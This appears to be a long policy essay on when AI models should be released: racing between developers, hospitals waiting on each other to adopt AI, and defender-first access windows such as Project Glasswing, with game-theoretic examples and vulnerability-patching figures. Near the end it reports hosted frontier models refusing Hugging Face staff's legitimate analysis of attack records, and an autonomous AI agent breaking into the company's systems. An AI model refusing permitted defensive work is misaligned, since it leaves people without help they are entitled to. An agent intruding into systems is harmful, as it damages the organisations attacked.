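The developer that releases is the one that has underestimated the danger. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may be the bidder who overestimated the item's value.

Racing and honest disagreement call for different remedies. A racing company may already know that its release is bad for society, so more evidence about the danger may not stop it, but a share of its rival's profits might. A well-meaning developer that has misjudged the danger needs to know what the others found. According to the *principle of conformity*, such developers should give weight to the group's judgement instead of acting alone.

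Developers can apply some of this reasoning without an agreement. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that people who learn from each other's behaviour suffer less from the curse. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each developer's judgement is right 90 percent of the time. A developer that judges the model safe, but knows that four others held it back because they judged it harmful, should put the odds of harm at 729 to 1. But a developer rarely knows whether its rivals are holding back a similar model or have not finished one.

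The curse also works in reverse, when any one of many people can block a release. If a beneficial model needs the consent of five reviewers, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 41 percent chance that they block it. With the same error rate, a majority vote would wrongly block a beneficial model, or wrongly release a harmful one, less than 1 percent of the time. These figures assume that people make independent mistakes. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would err together 10 percent of the time under any of these rules.

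Deferring to the group can therefore also do harm. Another forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The right to postpone lets each developer veto only its own model, so it does not protect against the curse. If every developer, government and safety tester could also block everyone else's releases, the greater worry would be that one of them would wrongly block a beneficial release.

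### Whether release dates respond to rivals

The clearest evidence of preemption concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.2. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*, he sent it after traffic to ChatGPT slowed, and told staff to pause projects such as advertising. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December and was bringing it forward. It came out on 11 December. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the launch was a direct result of the code red. Even if the reports are right, the release moved by less than three weeks, far less than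 the collapse in waiting time that models of preemption predict.

Releases that fall close together are weaker evidence. Qi treats the November 2025 model releases by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as a striking confirmation of the theory. Qi describes them as four releases in six days, but the dates given run from 12 to 24 November. And when its payoffs are worked out correctly, the theory predicts a gap between rivals' releases.

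Developers also seemed to be racing in September 2026, but launches were so frequent that some would probably have coincided by chance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all announced models on 2 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* reported that the two companies released new models within hours of each other on 22 September, days after the heads of both had called for a slowdown. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counted at least 10 to 12 new or updated models from large American developers that month, and 16 from ten Chinese companies. If 11 launches fell on random days in a 30-day month, the chance of at least two on the same day would be 88 percent.

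Companies also keep waiting while their rivals release. OpenAI announced its second delay of gpt-oss on the day Kimi K2 appeared. In 2026 it postponed parts of the release of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, by several weeks to build and test stronger protections, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026). Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI was trying to regain the lead from Anthropic at the time, as Singh reported in *OpenAI launches 'most intelligent' model, says it beat Anthropic*, so it had a strong commercial reason to hurry.

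OpenAI reduced its losses from waiting by restricting Astra's most advanced hacking features to vetted users. A developer that holds back only the dangerous part of a model can keep most of its other customers. In the two-period example, a company that bears all the harm and keeps 90 percent of the later benefits values waiting at 7.2 units and releasing now at 4.

### Reputation and liability

Fear of a rival is only one of the pressures on a company. A company that releases a dangerous model may lose customers, pay damages or attract stricter regulation. Suppose these consequences would cost it R units on top of its share of the harm. Releasing now is then worth

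16 − 12s − 0.2R

A company that bears a third of the harm would release at once if R were zero, because 12 is more than 8, but it would wait if R were above 20. If waiting also meant losing half of the later benefits, the company would wait only if R were above 40. Reputation and liability can therefore offset the fear of a rival, but they have to be stronger when competition is fiercer.

Qi similarly concludes that companies can keep promises to delay a release if others can see and punish violations. The release date can approach the planner's if reputation or liability makes companies bear part of the harm. Such promises are easier to keep when companies are patient and being first matters little. Qi sees Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause as evidence that competition weakens these commitments.

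Reputation works best against failures that customers notice and can trace to a particular model, so it does little to prevent an attack if nobody discovers which model the attacker used. Guerreiro and colleagues found that liability does little to restrain developers that have few assets or are too optimistic. Reputation can also make a company hurry, because a company known for being behind may find it harder to win back customers. Altman declared a code red after signs that OpenAI was losing customers to Google.

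## When everyone waits for someone else to go first

A company that fears a rival may release a model too soon, but organisations deciding whether to use the model may wait too long. If each can wait to see how the others fare, each would rather someone else took the first risk, and a good model may spread late or not at all. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains that people who act early give everyone else useful information. They have no reason to count this benefit to others when deciding when to act, so they may delay too long.

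### Two hospitals and one model

*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) gives the standard account of this waiting. In its model, firms have private information about whether an investment will be profitable, and each can watch the others before deciding whether to invest. The same reasoning applies to two hospitals considering an AI model (the numbers are invented).

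Suppose the model is equally likely to be good or bad. Adopting it costs 60 units, and it is worth 100 if good and nothing if bad. Each hospital runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. A hospital whose trial succeeds expects to gain 70 − 60 = 10 units from adopting. If it knew the other hospital's trial had also succeeded, it would put the probability that the model is good at 84 percent and expect to gain 24.5 units. If it knew the other trial had failed, it would put the probability at 50 percent and expect to lose 10.

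The hospitals keep their results secret, but each can see whether the other adopts. Waiting a year reduces any gain by 10 percent. After a successful trial, a hospital sees a 58 percent chance that the other's trial also succeeded. If the other hospital always adopts after a success, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.58 × 24.5 = 12.8 units, more than the 10 from adopting now. Each hospital therefore wants the other to go first, but if both wait, neither learns anything.

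In equilibrium, a hospital with a successful trial adopts at once with a probability p that makes the other hospital indifferent between adopting and waiting:

p × 12.8 = 10, so p = 0.78

A hospital that waits and sees no adoption cannot tell whether the other hospital's trial failed or that hospital is waiting too. It would expect to lose about 2 units by adopting the model, so it never does. If both trials succeed, there is about a 5 percent chance that neither hospital ever adopts, even though their combined evidence favours the model by more than five to one.

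Each hospital with a successful trial still expects 10 units, the same as if it had to decide at once. Being able to wait doesn't benefit the hospitals, because they lose as much from the delay as they gain by watching each other. Ohio State University lecture notes on the model derive this as a general result. Other people can be worse off, such as patients who would have benefited sooner. If one hospital always went first, it would expect 10 units and the other 12.8, but neither has a reason to volunteer.

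### Larger groups

Chamley and Gale found that, once a group is large enough, adding more firms only increases the number that wait. In very large groups, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. The collapse can happen even when the investment is good, because too few firms went first to show that it is.

Nica (2011), in *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision*, explains that firms wait only if they can react to each other soon enough. In the hospital example, nobody would wait if waiting cost more than about 30 percent of the gain. When firms can react very quickly, the process ends almost immediately, and investment may collapse after a few firms hesitate.

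Copying others can leave everyone better off. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models people who decide one after another and see how many of the last few took a risky action. When uninformed people are more willing to join a herd, the herd can reveal more about whether the action pays. If there are several equilibria, the one with the most imitation is best for everyone. But people in the model cannot choose when to decide, so the result does not show who would go first if they could.

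### When each participant helps the others

In Chamley and Gale's model, other people's choices are only evidence. Often they also change what a choice is worth, as when a safety standard becomes more useful with every company that adopts it. Park, Touri and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games*, study this case in a general model that is not about AI. Many people face a shared task of unknown difficulty θ, which is 0 on average and has a standard deviation of 1. Each receives a private signal of the difficulty with random noise, whose standard deviation is σ. The decision then has two stages:

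1. Each person joins the task or waits. Those with signals below some threshold join, because they think the task is easy.
2. Everyone who waited sees how many have joined, and then joins or stays out.

Someone who joins early receives a payoff equal to the share of people who eventually join, minus θ. Someone who joins late receives γ times that amount, where γ is between 0 and 1, so waiting forfeits more of the payoff when γ is low. Someone who never joins receives zero.

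With infinitely many people, the share who joined early reveals the difficulty exactly. If θ is below 1, everyone who waited then joins, because each gains if all do. If θ is above 1, they stay out, because even full participation would leave each of them with a loss. Park and colleagues then apply a with-and-without test:

V = welfare with the second stage − welfare without it

Their Theorem 3 shows that V is positive, meaning the option to wait helps, if γ is low enough for a given amount of noise, or if noise is low enough for a given γ. In the first case, people lose so much by waiting that most of those with good signals still join at once. They are also more willing to join because they know others will follow if the task is feasible. In the second case, people know the difficulty almost exactly but are unsure what others will do. Without a second stage, they join only if θ is below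 about 0.5, although everyone would gain from full participation up to 1, and the second stage closes this gap.

Outside these conditions the option can do harm. The table applies the formulas of Park and colleagues to four cases.

| Noise σ | γ | Welfare without the second stage | Welfare with it | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Any fixed value | 1.04 | 1.08 | +0.04 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.02 | +0.10 |
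| 2 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.04 | +0.05 |

In the third case, signals are so poor that people mostly go by the average task, which is worth joining. Without a second stage, 98 percent join. Adding one reduces the share who join at once to 62 percent, and those who join later lose a fifth of their payoff. Waiting lets people avoid tasks with θ above 1, but only 16 percent of tasks are that hard. In the fourth case, waiting provides the same information but reduces the payoff so little that it is worthwhile.

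In the third case, people's individual choices lead to a worse outcome than they could get with the same option. Someone at the threshold is indifferent between joining early and waiting. But if the task proves too hard, those who joined early take a loss, and each additional early participant would have made that loss smaller for the others. Nobody takes this into account, so too few people join early. A planner who could set the threshold would have nearly everyone join early, which would give a welfare of about 1.00.

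Two assumptions make the option to postpone look better than it may be in practice. The first is that people who wait learn the difficulty perfectly, although a handful of early participants could not teach them that much. The second is that those who wait join together whenever that is best for all of them, although each would stay out if they expected the others to.

### An earlier and more favourable result

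Park and colleagues built on Dasgupta's *Coordination and delay in global games* (2007), which found that the option to wait makes coordination failures less common when the noise in people's information is close to zero. An earlier version, *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (2001), gives exact formulas for a project that succeeds only if enough people invest. Suppose investing costs 30 units, and success pays 100 to early investors and 65 to late ones. If everyone must decide at once, the project succeeds as long as it needs no more than 70 percent of people to invest. If they may wait, it can succeed when it needs up to 79 percent.

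A large penalty for waiting leads more people to invest early but discourages the rest from following. A medium penalty therefore works best when there is little noise. If late investors received 95 or 40 units from success instead of 65, the project could need at most 73 or 75 percent of investors, respectively. When there is a lot of noise, a small penalty is better because people who invest early make too many mistakes.

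Dasgupta contrasts this with the "penguin effect", named after penguins that hesitate to enter the water, hoping another will test it for predators. Choi argued in 1997 that companies choosing a new technology might be better off without the right to wait. The companies in Dasgupta's model also hesitate, but they benefit from waiting because the confident ones go first and the others follow. Dasgupta disagrees with Park and colleagues less than it seems, because Dasgupta's calculations go up to a noise level of 1, where the second row of the table also shows a gain. Dasgupta also agrees that a planner could do better by getting more people to invest early.

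### Which AI decisions fit

The closest match is an organisation deciding whether to adopt an AI model that is already available. A hospital that adopts early shows others whether the AI model works, and it gains when others join, because suppliers then build better tools and more staff know how to use them. The match is weaker for welfare, because both theoretical models include only the welfare of those who decide. If an AI model harms patients or the public, hesitation may protect them, and a delay that is too long for the hospitals may be about right for society as a whole.

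A common safety measure also partly fits this pattern. If AI companies agreed to hold new models back for outside testing, each would lose less business when more of its rivals did the same. A company that was unsure whether the others would join could wait and see. Gale (1995), in *Dynamic coordination games*, found that such failures to coordinate disappear in a group of fixed size if its members can react to each other quickly enough. By contrast, when other people's choices are only evidence, quick reactions can lead to collapse. Waiting may even reassure others. Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2020), in *Coordination via Delay*, argue that someone who waits instead of taking the safe choice at once signals an intention to cooperate later.

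But a company may also benefit from a safety measure without taking part in it. Chamley's *Rational Herds* (2004) describes a hot room in which everyone wants the window open but nobody wants to get up to open it. Opening it also cools the room for those who stay seated. Park and colleagues' model leaves out this temptation to let others act, because people who stay out receive nothing.

The model of Park and colleagues does not fit developers competing to release AI systems. In the model, every extra participant raises everyone else's payoff. A developer can learn from a rival's release whether such systems are dangerous, which is a reason to go second, but the release also takes customers away. Theorem 3 therefore does not show whether the right to postpone helps in a race.

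### Evidence from hospitals and finance

The best evidence on adopters comes from American hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7 percent planned to start within a year. The rest planned to start later, had no plans or did not know.

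Hospitals that tested their older, predictive AI most thoroughly were less likely to be using generative AI already. Of those that checked most of their predictive AI for accuracy and bias and monitored it in use, 40 percent already used generative AI and another 40 percent planned to within a year. Among hospitals that did only one of these things, 61 percent already used it. The difference suggests caution, but the survey did not cover hospitals' reasons, and the careful ones may have been running their own tests instead of watching others.

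Whatever the reason, most hospitals did not wait long. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77 percent used generative AI in 2025, which they describe as far above what hospitals had planned. That comparison overstates the gap, because the 2024 figures covered only AI built into electronic health records. By that measure, 61 percent used it in 2025, slightly more than the 56 percent expected. Use still almost doubled in a year, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting stand-off. This could be the surge that Chamley and Gale predict once enough others have gone first, but better products would produce the same pattern.

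Hospitals have adopted AI fastest where mistakes are easier to correct. The most common use in 2025, found in 73 percent of hospitals, was software that writes notes from recorded appointments. Health leaders surveyed in November 2025 still considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (2025).

Some direct evidence suggests that organisations want to learn from others. ECG Management Consultants' *AI in Healthcare Isn't Waiting. Most Organizations Are* describes a consultancy survey in which health organisations said that case studies from their peers would speed up adoption more than product demonstrations or regulatory guidance. But organisations that want case studies may still act without them, and a consultancy that sells advice on adoption has an interest in the finding.

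Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked for views on a plan to help firms test AI in live markets. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) lists "first-mover reluctance" among the problems respondents raised, though only 15 of the 67 responses came from regulated firms. Many AI projects had worked in trials but gone no further. Respondents mostly blamed unclear rules, a shortage of skills and managers' fear of personal blame, not a wish to learn from competitors. But a bank that goes first may well reveal how the regulator will react, so unclear rules, like an untested product, can lead each firm to wait for another to go first.

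### Paying the first to move

If waiting is worth 12.8 units and adopting at once is worth 10, a payment of 2.8 units is enough to make a hospital go first. The payer should pay only one of the two hospitals. If both are paid, both adopt at once, neither learns from the other, and each expects the same 10 units as before, apart from the payment. If only one is paid, the other can wait and expect 12.8. When many hospitals are watching, the first adopter's experience is worth more in total, but the payment does not have to rise in proportion.

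Choosing who goes first can also backfire. In Dasgupta's example, if half of the investors had to decide early and the other half late, the project could succeed only if it needed at most 62 percent of them to invest. That limit is lower than if all decided at once, because early investors with poor signals would say no and could not change their minds. It is better to reward early action and let the most confident investors come forward.

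### Sharing test results

Hospitals can avoid the stand-off by comparing their trials before they decide. In the example, a hospital with a successful trial then adopts immediately, but only if the other trial also succeeded. It expects 0.58 × 24.5 = 14.2 units, more than it would from going first or waiting. Sharing also removes the reason to wait. Dengwei Qi (2022), in *Learning and Strategic Delay in a Dynamic Coordination Game*, found that an option to delay has no effect unless people learn something in the meantime.

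But when hospitals share trial results, they can end up free-riding on each other's testing instead of each other's adoption. With one shared trial, each hospital expects 5 units. A second trial raises this to 7.1, so a hospital that expects the other to run a trial will spend at most 2.1 units on its own, although the second trial is worth 4.2 to the two of them together. If a trial costs 3 units, only one hospital will run one. The hospitals could solve this by sharing results only with those that contribute their own.

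A regulator can also collect and publish the results. The FCA planned to start with two groups of roughly 5 to 10 firms and promised to publish an evaluation after about a year. When it announced the second group, the FCA (2026) said it would also report on good and poor practice in the industry. Participants get help from the regulator's staff, which rewards them for going first, and everyone else can learn from the published findings.

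### Fixed deadlines

A deadline makes everyone decide without seeing what others do. Each of the two hospitals expects 10 units on average with or without one. But a deadline raises from 78 to 100 percent the chance that a hospital with a successful trial adopts at once, which helps if patients or other hospitals benefit.

In Park and colleagues' model, a deadline removes the second stage, so it raises welfare only where V is negative. A deadline would raise welfare by 0.02 in one of the table's four cases and lower it by 0.04 to 0.10 in the others. It therefore suits decisions in which private information is poor and waiting is moderately harmful. A deadline also has to be credible. A supplier that offers a low price until the end of June will still want to sell to latecomers in July, and hospitals that expect this will wait anyway.

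## Early access for defenders before public release

A developer can give a new model first to the people who protect software, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. A *defender-first window* is a stage of a release in which only these defenders have the model.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text. The company feared that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk, so it released a small version first and larger ones over the following months. According to Commey, OpenAI released the weights of the largest version 264 days after the announcement. Until then, most outsiders had only the weaker versions, so they had time to think about misuse but could not use the full model to prepare for it.

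On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it was already using internally, but did not release the model to the public. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that such abilities would soon spread.

The early-access programme is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised to subsidise defenders with up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

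### How long to keep a software flaw secret

The idea of a head start comes from ordinary software security. Publishing a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) as soon as it is discovered shows attackers where to strike, but keeping it secret gives the software's vendor less reason to hurry with a patch, an update that fixes it. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) found that a coordinator should wait a limited time before publishing, long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make the vendor hurry.

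An invented example shows why. Suppose faster patches are more expensive, so that producing one within T weeks costs a vendor 100/T units. Until then, attackers who find the flaw themselves do 1 unit of harm a week. The sum of patch cost and harm, 100/T + T, is lowest at ten weeks, when it is 20 units. But a vendor that bears only a quarter of the harm will minimise 100/T + T/4 and take 20 weeks, which raises the total to 25. A ten-week deadline corrects this, as long as the vendor would rather finish in time than see the flaw published without a patch. If a two-week deadline forced the vendor to finish that fast, the total would be 52.

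The software industry has settled on giving vendors about 90 days to fix a flaw before it is made public. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that this custom works only if attackers do not already know the flaw, vendors can patch it before attackers rediscover it, and users can install the patch before attackers learn from it how to exploit the flaw. AI weakens all three conditions. Different people can now easily find the same flaw, and the time attackers need to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

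*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* finds that disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. Disclosure then gives away less, so keeping a single flaw secret is less valuable. A developer can still control who has the best tool for finding flaws.

### A race between patches and exploits

Landolt and colleagues model a contest between one defender and one attacker over up to three software flaws. Each can attempt one step a week. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker must find the flaw and build an *exploit*, a working method of attack. Once the defender has shipped a patch, the attacker can instead build an exploit by comparing the old and new software.

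A step's chance of succeeding in a given week depends on which AI model the player has. The table gives the estimates for Mythos Preview and for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before it in the study.

| Step | With Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Build an exploit from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
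| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 25 percent chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, so the average number of weeks for a series of steps is the sum of 1 divided by each step's weekly chance of success. Shipping always succeeds and takes one week. The averages below are for a single flaw, before any patch exists to copy from.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready after | Patch shipped after |
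|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A public release speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but the attacker more, so the attacker's lead grows from one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender has the new model, the patch comes out before the attack.

The full model gives the same pattern. One unit of welfare is the damage from a week's attack on a completely unpatched flaw. With two flaws over 48 weeks, the defender's welfare is −13.79 if both sides have GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and −13.22 if both have Mythos Preview, although attacks are about a quarter more frequent with Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker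 has only Opus 4.6, welfare rises to −9.47 and attacks are about as frequent as when both sides have GPT-4o.

The defender's longer list of steps explains only part of the attacker's advantage, although Landolt and colleagues give it as the reason. By the same arithmetic, if both sides had GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would need 39 to build an exploit. The attacker finishes first with later models because, in these estimates, exploit-building improved faster than any other step. If the next model improved patching more than exploit-building, a public release might favour the defender.

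### A 24-week head start

In the formal model, the developer decides how many weeks to keep a new AI system from the attacker. Its payoff is the defender's welfare minus 0.05 units for each week before public release. With two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks, which raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units compared with immediate public release and subtracts 1.2 units from the developer's payoff for the delay. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. Keeping the system from both sides is worse than either window because the defender then has no advantage.

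The 24-week figure means little outside the model. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the losses from delay, so they set them at 0.05, a value from the range in which a limited window is best. If the losses were three times as large, a 24-week window would do more harm than good, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile.

The abilities in the first table are also guesses. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, produced them after reading the same benchmark results. To test how much the guesses matter, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of abilities for each release, based on how far the five had disagreed. A defender-first window of some length was best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws. But five copies of one model probably share most of their errors, so their disagreement understates the uncertainty.

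In the same exercise, the typical recommended window for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, is 25 weeks, with a larger estimated gain than the window for Mythos Preview. Few people thought o4-mini needed half a year of restricted access. The window is this long because the exercise applies the same cost of delay to every release and counts only security benefits, so almost any improvement in hacking ability seems to justify a long wait.

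Some other simplifying assumptions favour the defender, namely that it can see exactly how far the attacker has got and that the attacker cannot steal the model, buy access to it through an intermediary or use a rival developer's model.

### When attackers have other routes

Commey's welfare model is based on the observation that withholding an AI model delays only people who lack a *substitute*, meaning another model or route that gives them the same capability. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal the weights or train its own model, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software probably cannot.

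In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. The discounted time for which a group has the capability while the developer withholds its model is

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

where ρ is the discount rate. This increases with λ, so restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. With ρ at 0.35, attackers then have 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90. Both would have 2.86 if the developer released the model at once.

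An immediate release therefore adds more to the group that is slower to find substitutes. After a year of restriction, there is a 39 percent chance that a sophisticated attacker still lacks a substitute and a 50 percent chance that a defender does. But Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, such as criminals with few skills who would use a powerful model only if it were easy to get. They have almost no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly all of it. Withholding a model from amateurs can therefore be well worth it even when withholding it from a government is pointless.

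Restrictions on models sometimes hamper defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff tried to analyse records of the attack with hosted frontier models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. They completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. This is a single incident, and safeguards caused the refusals, not a postponed release. But it shows that defenders, too, may need substitutes for restricted models.

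### Whether a window gives a head start

A defender-first window helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders complete this work at an average rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, Commey gives the probability as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window had no end. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes within the window.

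Suppose defenders need two years on average, so μ = 0.5, attackers find a substitute in three months, so λ = 4, and the window lasts one year. The probability is

0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) = 0.111 × 0.989 = 0.11

A year of exclusive access has only an 11 percent chance of giving defenders a head start. A longer window would hardly help, because the probability cannot exceed one in nine at defenders' current speed. If they worked twice as fast, it would rise to 20 percent. Spending money on patching can therefore improve security more than extending the restriction by some months.

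In Commey's baseline case, defenders need about five months on average. The same formula gives 60 percent for a six-month window and 70 percent for a year. The first months of exclusive access therefore provide most of the protection, as long as defenders can work that fast.

### Which release policy does best

Commey compares four policies for releasing a finished model. Under controlled access, people can only ever use the model through the developer or with the developer's approval. Under the other three, the developer publishes the weights, either immediately or after giving defenders early access, and with either safeguards or almost none. Skilled attackers can remove the safeguards, but many casual attackers will not.

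Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions and records which policy gives the highest welfare in each. The assumptions include how quickly attackers find substitutes and how much the public gains from access. The wide ranges in the last column allow more extreme assumptions.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline case | Best in (reference ranges) | Best in (wide ranges) |
|---|---|---|---|
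| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window, then weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrow ranges, controlled access is best in only 7.7 percent of cases and minimally restricted weights in 0.5 percent. An analyst can therefore make controlled access look like a rare exception or a leading choice by changing the ranges. Commey says the shares are not probabilities. With the reference ranges, the defender-first window's advantage is negligible in about a fifth of the cases where it is best.

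The changes within the reference ranges are more useful than the totals. Controlled access is best in 2.5 percent of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. How quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes matters less, with the share falling from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 percent in the fastest. Anyone deciding whether to withhold a model should therefore ask how many new attackers a release would create, as well as whether determined attackers could get the capability elsewhere.

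None of the four policies exactly matches a common alternative, in which defenders get a model first and the public later gets it through the developer's servers. This form of early access might do better than the one in the table, because the developer could still withdraw the model after the public release.

### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a test of these models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

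Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the clearest success with early access. Its developers found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as they found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had released the model publicly at the start, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws while Mozilla was still fixing them.

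On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Giving two hundred partners access can protect many people who use their products, but it leaves out most of the people who write and defend software.

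The company widened access again on 6 October, when it opened a programme with three levels of vetting for security teams. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and it is a poor measure of protection because it includes flaws that may not have been fixed.

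### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic publishes figures on repairs to open-source software, which has public code and is often maintained by volunteers. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97, or 6 percent (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches, or 12 percent (Anthropic, 2026). The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because by November the company had stopped counting many duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

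VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, arrived at a much lower count. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, which is a repair rate of about 4 percent.

The discrepancy already existed in September, when Garrity found 202 fixes in the ledger but 421 reported on Anthropic's dashboard, and could not reconcile the two counts (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Between the two reviews, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. The dashboard is meant to include patches that maintainers released without an announcement, which may explain part of the gap. By either count, most of the reported flaws were still unfixed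 seven months after the launch.

In May, maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious flaws, and Anthropic gave three reasons. Most of the flaws were still within the usual 90-day window, the company had probably failed to notice some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. By November, the 90 days had passed for the older reports, but maintainers were still overloaded. Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

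The theoretical models help explain why Mozilla did well and open-source projects did not. Mozilla has a high μ because its paid staff can change their own code. A volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings has a low μ, however good the AI model that finds the flaws. Anthropic reported a similar contrast between its customers and open-source maintainers. Companies used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own software.

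In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If a substitute takes nine months to appear on average and the early-access window lasts six, the formula gives defenders who need three months for repairs, as a browser company might, a 70 percent chance of a head start. Defenders who need two years, as a volunteer project might, have a 16 percent chance.

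Landolt and colleagues' model does not include a large repair backlog, because its defender has at most three flaws to repair. Their 24-week window would have ended on 22 September 2026, with thousands of reported flaws still open. That backlog alone does not show that Anthropic should have waited longer. Commey suggests ending a window when certain results are achieved, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of on a set date. For that to work, the developer would also have to pay for repairs, or the backlog could postpone the public release indefinitely.

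### What the critics dispute

Some critics doubt that the findings matter as much as Anthropic suggests. Of the findings in the ledger that maintainers also assessed, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as serious, but maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed but minor. Such reports take up time that maintainers could spend on serious flaws. According to Anthropic, outside firms judged 94.2 percent of the reports they checked first to be valid, but the company now sends many reports to maintainers unchecked.

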